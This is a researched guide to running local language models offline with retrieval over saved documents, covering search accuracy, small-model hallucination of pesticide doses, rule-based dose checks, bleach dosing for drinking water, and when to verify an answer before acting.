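| Ready.gov in English, December 2024 | 2.3 GB |

A phone with 10 GB free can hold offline copies of iFixit and Ready.gov along with a small model. The shortest version of Wikipedia, which has only the introduction to each article, is a poor choice for practical instructions. The introduction to an article on bleach, for example, is unlikely to include a dose for drinking water. Kiwix shrinks iFixit's images for people with slow connections, so a small connector may be hard to make out. Kiwix acknowledges that full-size images would be more practical.

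### Retrieval step by step

A user can search these documents and read the pages without a language model. With retrieval, software does the search and a model writes an answer from the results. Indian Railways' *Working with Local LLMs, Offline* (2026), a handbook for trainees, explains how to set this up on an ordinary computer with free programs, one to run the model and another, AnythingLLM, to manage the documents.

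The software begins by splitting each document into passages. If a split separates "10 drops per litre" from the heading "1% bleach", the model may receive a dose without the bleach strength it applies to. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Healthier LLMs* by splitting 687 British public health documents at their headings and attaching the headings to each passage. Search also tended to rank passages lower once they exceeded 700 to 800 words, even when they held the answer.

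Next, the software builds an index. A keyword index records which words occur in each passage, and a common scoring method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. An embedding model instead converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about "making flood water drinkable" can then match a page about "emergency disinfection" even though the two share no words.

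When the user asks a question, the software ranks the passages by how well they match it. Many systems use both methods and combine the rankings with a formula such as

score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank).

The formula favours passages that both methods rate fairly well. A passage that comes 1st by keywords and 20th by embeddings scores 1/61 + 1/80 ≈ 0.029. One that comes 5th in both scores 2/65 ≈ 0.031, so it ranks higher.

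Finally, the software pastes the best passages into a prompt together with the question. The local model writes an answer, and the software usually adds a reference to the document. It is better for ordinary code to take the page number from the index than for the model to write it. A correct page number only identifies the passage that the model received, so the user still has to open the page to check whether the answer matches it.

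If the answers seem to ignore the documents, the user may have forgotten to press the button that indexes them, or asked the question in a workspace that doesn't contain them. Indian Railways warns about both mistakes.

### When search finds the wrong passage

In Feldman and colleagues' test, keyword search alone put the right passage among the first ten results for 91% of questions. Combining it with an embedding model of only 0.15 billion parameters, small enough for almost any phone, raised this to 98%. But a language model had written the questions from the passages, so the questions probably used much of the same vocabulary.

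Farmers' questions are harder to match to the right passage. Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, tested search on 900 Bengali questions about 284 official farming publications from Bangladesh. The best method, which combined keywords and embeddings, put the right passage in the first ten results for 54% of the questions. This figure may be slightly low, because only one exact passage counted as correct for each question and others might also have answered it.

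The overall figure doesn't show how much the results depended on wording. Google's embedding model found the right passage for 97% of safety questions in formal language, with product codes and crop variety names, but for only 9% of questions in farmers' own words. Keyword search found it for 54% and 52%, respectively. In one example, a farmer asks what to do about chickpea plants with yellowing, drooping leaves. The answer is in a passage about "wilt disease", a term the farmer didn't use.

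Settings mattered just as much. Using Google's embedding model in the wrong mode cut its overall success from 46% to 6%, and two small general-purpose embedding models found the right passage less than 1% of the time. These figures are for Bengali, and English should be easier for most models. Still, a person who sets up retrieval at home can't assume the default settings work. A quick test is to find the answers to ten questions in the documents, ask those questions in everyday words, and count how often the right page comes up.

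### What small models do with the right passage

Retrieving the right passage doesn't help if the model fails to use it. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave small models Wikipedia passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, when given the passage, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone. Adding such a passage also reduced its accuracy to 58.4% on questions it had answered correctly without one. Pandey concludes that retrieval often does more harm than good for models of this size.

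That conclusion seems too strong. The scoring required an exact match, so a model that answered "between 1887 and 1889" instead of "1889" got no credit. Looser scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. More importantly, Pandey chose passages by checking that they contained the words of the answer, and some may have mentioned them only in passing. A passage that mentions Denmark for some other reason doesn't help answer which country Jutland is in, so ignoring it isn't an error.

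The experiment is better evidence that irrelevant passages can do harm. In a smaller trial with ordinary search, which rarely found the answer, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 24% to about 17%. Telling a 3B model that it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

*KrishokChat* used passages that did answer the question. Researchers at North South University in Dhaka built the benchmark from the same 284 publications. In one part, each model answered 346 questions about how to treat pests, diseases and other crop problems, once from memory and once with the right passage supplied. An answer counted as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the source. Most incorrect answers either left out the treatment or contained a chemical hallucination, meaning a chemical or dose that the source didn't support.

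| Model | Correct, closed-book | Correct, with passage | Hallucinated, closed-book | Hallucinated, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.3% | 41.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 35.6% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.7% | 54.1% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.9% | 49.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 FL (online) | 43.6% | 51.7% | 15.9% | 4.9% |

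Qwen2.5 7B, which did badly in Pandey's test, scored three times as high with the passage. Small models can use a document if it contains what they need. The scoring of correct answers was somewhat harsh, because models got no credit for naming the active ingredient instead of the product.

But every model had a hallucination rate of at least 4%, even with the right passage in the prompt. In one example, the source recommends 2 g of the fungicide mancozeb per litre for a rice disease, but the model recommended 5 g of a different fungicide, carbendazim. A farmer couldn't spot the error from the answer alone, but would see it at once by opening the source.

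The two small general models hallucinated more often with the passage than without it. Without it, they rarely recommended any treatment, so they had few chances to be wrong. Among answers that were either correct or hallucinated, the hallucinated share with the passage rose from 12% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 20% to 7% for Gemma 4 26B. A passage therefore seems to make a small model more useful without necessarily making its recommendations more trustworthy.

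These results assume a perfect search. As a rough estimate of the whole process, suppose that search finds the right passage 54% of the time, as it did with the 900 farming questions, and that a wrong passage does no harm. Qwen2.5 7B would then be correct

0.54 × 41% + 0.46 × 13% ≈ 28%

of the time, about twice its closed-book score but well short of 41%. Pandey's results suggest that wrong passages do some harm, so the true figure could be lower.

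### A specialized model that ignores its documents

KrishokChat-4B is a version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B that the Dhaka team trained on questions and answers from the benchmark. Without documents, it did nearly as well as a model several times its size, but giving it the right passage did not improve its results. The training may have taught it to answer from memory regardless of what else is in the prompt. Anyone combining a specialized model with their own documents should test whether the documents change its answers.

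The benchmark also has 323 requests that a careful adviser wouldn't answer straight away. The right response to 51 of them is to decline, for example because the farmer wants a pesticide for a pest that nobody has identified. For the other 272, it is to ask for a missing detail, such as the crop. KrishokChat-4B declined once and never asked for a missing detail. The developers attribute this to training on examples that always contain an answer.

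This is plausible, but the results don't include Gemma 4 E4B before the extra training, so the drop is relative to other models. Those models also did poorly. Qwen2.5 7B declined 35% of the requests it should have declined, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 12%. Both asked for the missing detail in about 1% of cases, and even gpt-oss-120b did so in only 21%. In the power cut, the model likewise answered the bleach question without asking about the bottle, and a stored copy of the CDC table wouldn't necessarily have made it ask.

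### Putting the checks outside the model

If a model rarely asks for missing details, ordinary software can ask for them instead. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advice system that applies fixed rules before and after the model runs. The system can use an online model or run KrishokChat-4B locally.

The rules first filter out requests that the system shouldn't handle, so these don't reach the model. Someone who asks how to apply the highly toxic weedkiller paraquat gets the number of a farm helpline, and someone who mentions poisoning gets the emergency number.

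The next rule uses a short list of crop names and some pattern matching to check whether a question names a crop. If a farmer asks which pesticide to use on yellow spots without naming the plant, the system doesn't search. It shows a list of crops to choose from, along with some advice that involves no chemicals. Of 200 real questions from farmers, the rule stopped all 30 that named no crop and let the other 170 through. The language models in the KrishokChat test almost never stopped such questions.

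The system then restricts the search to that crop. The team tested this with 400 difficult questions, full of dialect and vague descriptions, and counted how often the first five results included a passage that named only other crops. This happened for 146 questions (36.5%) with an open search and 121 (30%) after adding the correct crop to the search. The improvement was small because a page about potato blight still shares most other words with a question about tomato blight.

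A filter then removed every remaining passage that it recognized as being about another crop. This brought the count to zero, but the count used the same list of crop names as the filter, so it couldn't include crops that weren't listed. When the team checked 30 sets of results by hand, four still included unlisted crops, such as carrot and sweet potato. The results also often missed the right disease. With or without the filter, the first five results included it for only 20 of the 120 questions with a known disease.

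If the farmer adds a photo, a separate program identifies the crop in it. If the photo and the text don't match, the system withholds chemical advice until the farmer picks one. The system caught 453 of 454 mismatches and raised no false alarms on 454 matching pairs, although 400 of the mismatches were artificial.

After the model writes a draft, a final rule compares every dose with the retrieved passages and with the range that Bangladesh's agricultural research institutes permit. It deletes any sentence whose dose has no support. The team inserted 118 errors into 38 good answers, and the check caught 114 without rejecting any of the originals. On a larger set, it caught 296 of 350. It found every overdose and underdose, but only 85% of wrong chemicals, 73% of wrong units and 65% of invented waiting times between spraying and harvest.

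The dose check is the most convincing part because simple software is good at comparing two numbers. It still depends on retrieving the right passage. Natural errors may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. Deleting a sentence leaves the farmer without a dose, which is safer than a wrong dose but means they have to look it up.

Reza and colleagues note that their system covers six crop groups, that the search test assumed the crop was known, and that the dose check covers only doses and similar details. Nobody has yet measured whether farmers who use the system make better decisions. Sesame isn't among the six groups, so the system as tested wouldn't have had the right documents for Wu.

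A database can show whether a product is approved for a certain crop, a question that text search handles poorly. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a system for Ghana that checks each draft against a database of registered pesticides, growth stages and dose limits. According to an automatic judge, 94% of the system's responses to simulated questions met all the safety rules, or 86% when it ran on an open-weight 9B model. An extension officer also reviews new drafts before farmers receive them, a safeguard that a person alone with a laptop doesn't have.

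Most people won't build anything like this, but they can do the same steps by hand. They can name the crop or product before searching, reject any page about a different one, and then compare each number in the answer with the page.

### Old documents, tables and gaps

Stored documents go out of date without any visible sign. To update a Kiwix file, the user has to download a whole new copy. How recent that copy is depends on where it comes from. World Possible's *iFixit* (2023), a download page for offline schools and libraries, offers a version from March 2023, while the iFixit folder on the Dutch download server NLUUG changed in March 2026.

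How much a document's age matters depends on the subject. The manual for a ten-year-old washing machine is still accurate, and guidance on boiling water changes slowly, but pesticides can lose their approval. The Bangladeshi publications date from 1999 to 2024, and *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* tested only whether search found the right passage, not whether its advice was still current. A search could therefore succeed by the benchmark's standard and return a passage recommending a product that is no longer approved. If a collection holds several editions of one document, the model may also mix them. GROW's weed scientists suspected a similar problem, outdated labels, behind some chatbot errors.

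*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the source, publication date and region with every passage. This is also sensible for a home collection, where putting the date and country in the file name is enough. When a new label arrives, the old one should come out of the index. Rebuilding the index took a fifth of a second on the KrishokTech team's laptop.

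A scanned page is a picture, so software has to convert it to text before it can be searched. That conversion can misread a decimal point or scramble the columns of a table. If a reader can't select a sentence in the PDF, the page has no text to search.

Tables are hard for small models even after conversion. KrishokChat has 335 test questions about tables from the official publications, such as fertilizer recommendations. With the right table in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b gave exactly the right answer 45% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 29%, Llama 3.1 8B 9% and KrishokChat-4B 2%. Some answers probably failed only because of their wording, but partial credit raised Llama's score only to 13%. This matters for practical instructions because doses, torque settings and part numbers are often in tables.

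A collection may also lack the answer. Pandey used about 2% of English Wikipedia, and search found no passage containing the answer to any of 500 questions about obscure subjects. Basic search software still returns its closest matches when nothing fits. Someone who hasn't saved the manual for their washing machine may therefore get instructions from another machine's manual, with a page reference. Checking the model number on the cited page can catch this error.

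### Choosing between the model, retrieval and the page

The documents make three set-ups possible.

| Set-up | What the user reads | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | A generated answer | A wrong or missing value, with nothing to compare it with |
| Model with retrieval | A generated answer and a page reference | The wrong passage, or a misreading of the right one |
| Search without a model | The original page | No relevant page, because the user searched for the wrong words |

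No study seems to have had people do a practical job with each of these, so any ranking has to rely on tests of the parts. For critical values, reading the original page looks best. It avoids the hallucinations that remained in 4% to 7% of KrishokChat's answers, and the user sees the table with its headings and the surrounding warnings. It is also much faster. In KrishokTech, keyword search typically took 0.027 seconds, while the local model needed 24 seconds to write 150 tokens on an ordinary processor.

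A user reading the page directly can also misread a table, and a 40-page manual is hard to search on a small screen. Vocabulary is a bigger problem, because a person who types "yellow drooping leaves" into a keyword search may never reach the page on wilt disease.

A model can help with that at little risk. The user can ask it what the problem might be called, search for each suggested term and read the pages that come up. If a suggestion is wrong, the page will usually describe something that doesn't match the plant, and the user loses only a minute. Retrieval also helps when the documents are in another language. With English questions and Bengali documents, keyword search found almost nothing, but embeddings found the right passage 42.5% of the time.

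Retrieval is better than the model alone for most purposes, provided the user opens the source page before acting on a number. It improves safety more in larger models, and mainly helps small ones answer more questions. Feldman and colleagues found that smaller open-weight models with retrieval could match or beat larger ones without it on multiple-choice questions about public health. For someone whose laptop can't run a bigger model, adding good documents may be the cheaper improvement.

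Any set-up is worth testing once with the device in flight mode before it is needed, because some apps store only a link to a document or use an online service for the search. The few most important pages, such as the bleach table, are also worth printing in case the battery runs out during a power cut.

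## Deciding whether to act on an answer: a worked example

Someone with a local model, a few saved documents and several ways to check an answer still has to decide whether it is good enough to follow. No published study seems to have tested a complete procedure for making that decision. The procedure below draws on evidence about both online and local models, and parts of it rest only on common sense.

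### The procedure

1. State the exact product, place and conditions in the question.
2. Mark the critical values in the answer, such as doses, times, temperatures and part numbers.
3. For each one, ask what would happen if it were too high, too low or meant for a different product.
4. Check each value against a label, a saved document or a calculation, starting with those that could do the most harm.
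5. Try the result on a small scale if failure would do little damage and show up quickly.
6. Stop if a step could do severe, permanent harm and there is no way to check it.

Good evidence supports the first step. CDC's dose for 1% bleach is five times its dose for ordinary bleach, and the small general models in the KrishokChat test asked for a missing detail only about 1% of the time, so the user has to state the bleach's concentration.

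Some evidence also supports checking an answer against the document itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers with either the source PDF alone or extra help. When that help was an explanation from a language model, they accepted more answers and missed errors, and they judged lists and summaries slightly less accurately than with the PDF alone. A procedure is a list, so reading the page is probably better than asking the model why its answer is right.

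The second, third and fifth steps rest mostly on judgement. Nobody seems to have measured whether marking the critical values helps people find errors. A small trial would very likely have saved Wu's sesame, but that is one case. The last step is deciding how much risk to accept, which no experiment can settle.

### Sorting tasks by risk

The ratings in this table are judgements too, and they assume an ordinary household or farm.

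| Task | Severity of an error | Reversible? | Ease of checking | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a stain from a cushion | Low | Partly | Easy, on a hidden patch | Try it there first |
| Disinfect water with bleach | High | No, once someone drinks it | Easy with the label and a dose table | Check strength and dose first |
| Mix two cleaning products | Severe | No | Hard | Don't; use one product |
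| Replace a tap washer | Low to moderate | Mostly | Easy; leaks are visible | Turn off the water, then go ahead |
| Tighten a car's wheel nuts | Severe | No | Easy with the car's manual | Find the torque first |
| Repair the inside of a microwave | Severe | No | Hard for a beginner | Leave it to a technician |
| Sow a row of beans | Low | Yes, by sowing again | Easy, on the packet | Go ahead |
| Spray a field with herbicide | High | No | Easy with the current label | Look for the crop on the label, then spray a test strip |

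The decision depends on how easily the answer can be checked and how quickly a mistake causes harm, as well as how severe the harm is. Loose wheel nuts and a charged capacitor can both kill, but the car's manual gives the correct torque, whereas a beginner has no easy way to confirm that a capacitor is safe to touch. Mixing cleaners is ruled out because the harm is immediate. According to ATSDR, the US agency for toxic substances, chlorine gas at 30 parts per million causes immediate chest pain, vomiting and coughing, and 430 parts per million usually kills within 30 minutes.

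### Which bleach and which water

The person in the power cut can now go through the procedure properly. A better question for the model would be, "How many drops of regular, unscented 6% bleach do I need for one litre of clear, cool tap water after a flood?"

Before working out a dose, it makes sense to rule out cases where no dose would help. EPA and CDC both prefer boiling, and suggest bleach for people who can't boil their water. EPA accepts only regular, unscented chlorine bleach labelled as suitable for disinfection and sanitizing, which excludes colour-safe bleach and anything with added cleaners. The bottle should also be less than a year old and have been stored at room temperature.

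Bleach doesn't remove heavy metals, salts or most other chemicals from water, and CDC says it doesn't remove radioactive materials either. EPA advises against using water that is dark, smells odd or has material floating in it. Water from radiators or a heating boiler is also unsuitable. For *Cryptosporidium*, CDC recommends chlorine dioxide tablets, because ordinary chlorine tablets don't kill it.

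### From drops to milligrams

The critical values left are the strength, the number of drops, the volume of water and the waiting time. A drop is about 0.05 mL, and 6% bleach contains about 60 mg of sodium hypochlorite per mL. Two drops in a litre therefore give

2 × 0.05 mL × 60 mg/mL = 6 mg of sodium hypochlorite per litre.

Water guidelines count chlorine instead, and 74.5 mg of sodium hypochlorite is equivalent to 71 mg of chlorine. The dose is then

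6 × 71/74.5 ≈ 5.7 mg of chlorine per litre.

The same calculation works for the other official doses and for two possible mistakes.

| What is in the bottle | Amount added | Chlorine per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 6% bleach | 2 drops per litre (CDC, EPA) | 5.7 mg |
| 8.25% bleach | 2 drops per litre (CDC, EPA) | 7.9 mg |
| 8.25% bleach | 6 drops per US gallon (EPA) | 6.2 mg |
| 1% bleach | 10 drops per litre (CDC) | 4.8 mg |
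| 6% bleach | 20 drops per litre (tenfold error) | 57 mg |
| 1% bleach | 2 drops per litre (wrong strength) | 1 mg |

The correct doses all come to between about 5 and 8 mg of chlorine per litre. EPA's instructions for a different product, granular calcium hypochlorite, give nearly the same dose. One part of a solution containing about 500 mg of chlorine per litre, added to 100 parts of water, comes to about 5 mg per litre.

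Field tests suggest this is enough for most water. *Sodium hypochlorite dosage for household and emergency water treatment* (Wilhelm, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of chlorine doses on water from 158 sources in 22 countries. It recommends 1.88 mg per litre for clear water from protected sources and 3.75 mg per litre for water from poorer sources. The dose for 6% bleach is three times the first figure and one and a half times the second.

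Some researchers consider the American dose too high. *Researchers question emergency water treatment guidelines* (2014) describes a study by Daniele Lantagne and colleagues, who gave the EPA's recommended dose at the time as 5.55 to 8.67 mg per litre and found that a lower dose was enough. They may be right about the water they tested, but floodwater can be much dirtier. In the tests by Wilhelm and colleagues, water from poorer sources failed to meet the chlorine criteria eight hours after the 3.75 mg dose in about one case in six. For a few days in an emergency, some excess chlorine seems reasonable as a margin of safety.

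The dose is also above the usual limits for tap water. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2009) allow 4 mg of chlorine per litre, and *Chlorine* (2014), from Australia's health research council (NHMRC), sets a guideline of 5 mg. But those limits apply to the chlorine left in the water when people drink it, and some of an emergency dose reacts with dirt first. The Australian guideline also assumes an adult drinks two litres a day, and it includes a hundredfold safety factor.

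### What the calculation can and can't catch

If the model says 20 drops instead of two, the result is 57 mg per litre, far above the other figures. The taste would also reveal the error, since NHMRC reports that most people would refuse water with more than 25 mg of chlorine per litre. In one case, 150 people drank water with 50 mg per litre without adverse effects, while mouth and throat irritation appeared above 90 mg. This overdose would therefore be unpleasant but probably not dangerous.

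A tenfold underdose is worse because people may drink the water without noticing. Treating 20 litres of water takes 40 drops of 6% bleach. If the model's answer is four, the water gets only 0.57 mg of chlorine per litre, which the calculation also shows.

The mistake from the original power cut is different. The user has 1% bleach, but the model assumes 6%, and the user puts 6% into the calculation. The result is the expected 5.7 mg, but the water gets only about 1 mg. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this mistake, so the user has to read the strength on the bottle.

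EPA's smell test is a partial backup. People typically notice chlorine in water at about 0.6 mg per litre, according to NHMRC. Dirty water would probably use up a 1 mg dose within the 30 minutes, and the lack of smell would warn the user. In cleaner water, enough chlorine might remain to pass the test, but an underdose matters less there. The test can also reveal old bleach that has become weaker than its label states.

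The Regional Water Providers Consortium's *Treating Emergency Water* recommends discarding the water and finding another source if there is still no smell after a second dose.

Small differences between official instructions don't matter much here, because the user is looking for errors of a factor of five or ten. The EPA equates 16 drops with a quarter of a teaspoon, but 16 drops are about 0.8 mL and a quarter-teaspoon is about 1.2 mL. The Regional Water Providers Consortium treats an eighth of a teaspoon, eight drops and 0.75 mL as the same amount, though these range from 0.4 to 0.75 mL. In a gallon of water, that range of 6% bleach gives a dose of 6 to 11 mg per litre, and either end would be acceptable.

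Getting the right supplies may be harder than calculating the dose. In a survey connected with the 2014 study, none of the households had the right kind of bleach, and few had anything suitable to measure it with. A correct dose from a model won't help someone who has only scented bleach and no dropper.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and for some tasks it isn't worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the answer contains a serious error, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of checking or waiting. Acting without a check makes sense only if

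p × L < C.

Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule since the early twentieth century. Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value* that a person should pay for protection when the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. In the studies Richardson cites, that ratio was 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and 0.02 to 0.05 for fruit growers. A grower at the lower end should protect the crop even if the chance of damage is only a little over 2%.

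Here are two examples with invented numbers.

| | Sowing beans | Spraying a field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 20% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | $5 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss | $1 | $400 |
| Cost of checking | $10 for a trip to the garden shop | $50 for a test strip and a day's delay |
| Decision | Sow | Check |

The beans aren't worth the trip even if the answer is certain to be wrong, because the user would lose only $5. If the seed packet is in a drawer, though, the user may as well read it, since that takes almost no effort.

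For the field, acting without checking the answer would make sense only if the chance of error were below 50/20,000, or one in 400. Calculating this threshold is often easier than guessing p, because the user then only has to judge whether the model is that reliable. No test of a local model comes close to showing that it is. Valid-plan rates can't simply replace p in the formula, since many failed plans do no damage and some valid ones leave out the dose.

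Checks also miss some errors. If a test strip reveals 80% of serious errors, it saves 0.8 × $400 = $320 on average, still far more than $50. If calling a pesticide dealer as well raises that share to 95%, the call saves another 0.15 × $400 = $60, so the farmer should make it if it costs less than that. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents, in which a stronger check is worth its extra cost only if it prevents at least that much extra loss.

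Writing the numbers down may be worthwhile because intuition can give a very different answer. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Most doctors gave a threshold of 20% to 50%, but calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment gave 2% to 3%. The doctors weren't necessarily being irrational, since in one study including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

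Richardson points out that the basic rule requires a number for every loss and assumes that the user cares only about the average result over many decisions. Neither condition suits a mistake that could blind or kill someone, so the last step of the procedure is to stop, whatever the formula gives.

### When waiting is dangerous

A reasonable objection is that in an emergency, imperfect advice may be better than none. If someone is bleeding heavily, spending an hour looking for a manual could be fatal.

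The rule already allows for this, because C includes the harm from waiting. Doctors seem to reason similarly. In one study reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, doctors considered hypothetical patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. They were willing to treat a stable hospital patient once the chance of tuberculosis reached about 80%, and an unstable one once it reached 3.4%.

The objection is convincing for the bleach. A thirsty person with no other water and no way to boil it is probably better off adding two drops per litre without checking the dose than drinking untreated floodwater, since even ten times too much would be unlikely to do serious harm. The most important check is reading the strength on the bottle, and even this person has time for it because it takes only a few seconds.

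The case for acting on an answer is weaker when the advice itself could injure someone, and small models can give very poor first-aid advice. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) tested Google's old Gemma 2B on 41 first-aid questions and had four large models score the answers from 0 to 5. The ordinary 4-bit version averaged 1.26, and 65% of its ratings were 0 or 1, meaning a wrong, empty or dangerous answer. Extra training and retrieval raised the average to 2.51 and cut the share of 0s and 1s to 13%, but no answer received a 5. A medical professional who scored some of the answers gave similar marks.

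One question was about a forearm wound that was still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. Without retrieval, the trained model recommended another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure, then more pressure after that, but the guideline called for a tourniquet. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the system isn't ready for emergencies and could harm someone who follows its advice.

The scoring was strict and followed Australian and New Zealand guidelines. An answer that recommended abdominal thrusts for choking could score at most 1, although American guidelines recommend them for adults. Because guidelines differ by country, a first-aid question needs to include the location, just as a farming question does.

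Other results are much better. *Pocket RAG* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested phone-sized models on 200 multiple-choice questions based on a World Health Organization manual. Gemma 3 1B answered 77.5% correctly without reference material and 90% with the WHO material stored on the device. But picking one of four options is easier than writing instructions, and the stored material came from the same source as the questions.

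*Survival LLM* is a free offline assistant with a library of emergency documents. Its developer graded answers to 22 blackout and first-aid questions. An 8B model got the main point right 14 times and a 27B model 21 times. The exact scores are uncertain with so few questions, but the gap is large enough to favour the bigger model if the computer can run it.

None of these tests compared people who had a model with people without one, so they don't show whether imperfect advice is better than none. Imperfect advice could be worse if it replaces a sensible instinct or delays a call for help. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* found that three online models added irrelevant first aid to their answers about heart attacks, such as how to treat severe bleeding or use an EpiPen. A frightened person might read all of that before calling an ambulance.

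The user also usually has other sources of help. A phone without internet access may still be able to call the emergency number, and the American Red Cross has an app with first-aid instructions already stored on the phone. Both are better to try first than a generated answer. If only the model is available, it seems sensible to ask for just the next action and to start with steps that are unlikely to do harm, such as pressing on a bleeding wound. A dangerous step that the user can't check is justified only if doing nothing would clearly be worse.

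Checking is easiest before the emergency. Williams (2026), in *An AI Chatbot For The Apocalypse*, notes that installing *Survival LLM* requires the internet, as does saving official pages. Those pages may be unavailable later even if the connection works. Goldin (2026), in *Build Your Information Emergency Kit*, reports that European governments took websites offline in October 2026 because of two critical security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and that 32 British government services were still unavailable on October 22. Goldin recommends paper copies. A card taped to the bleach bottle could list the bleach's strength and the number of drops per litre, the two values that went wrong in the power cut.
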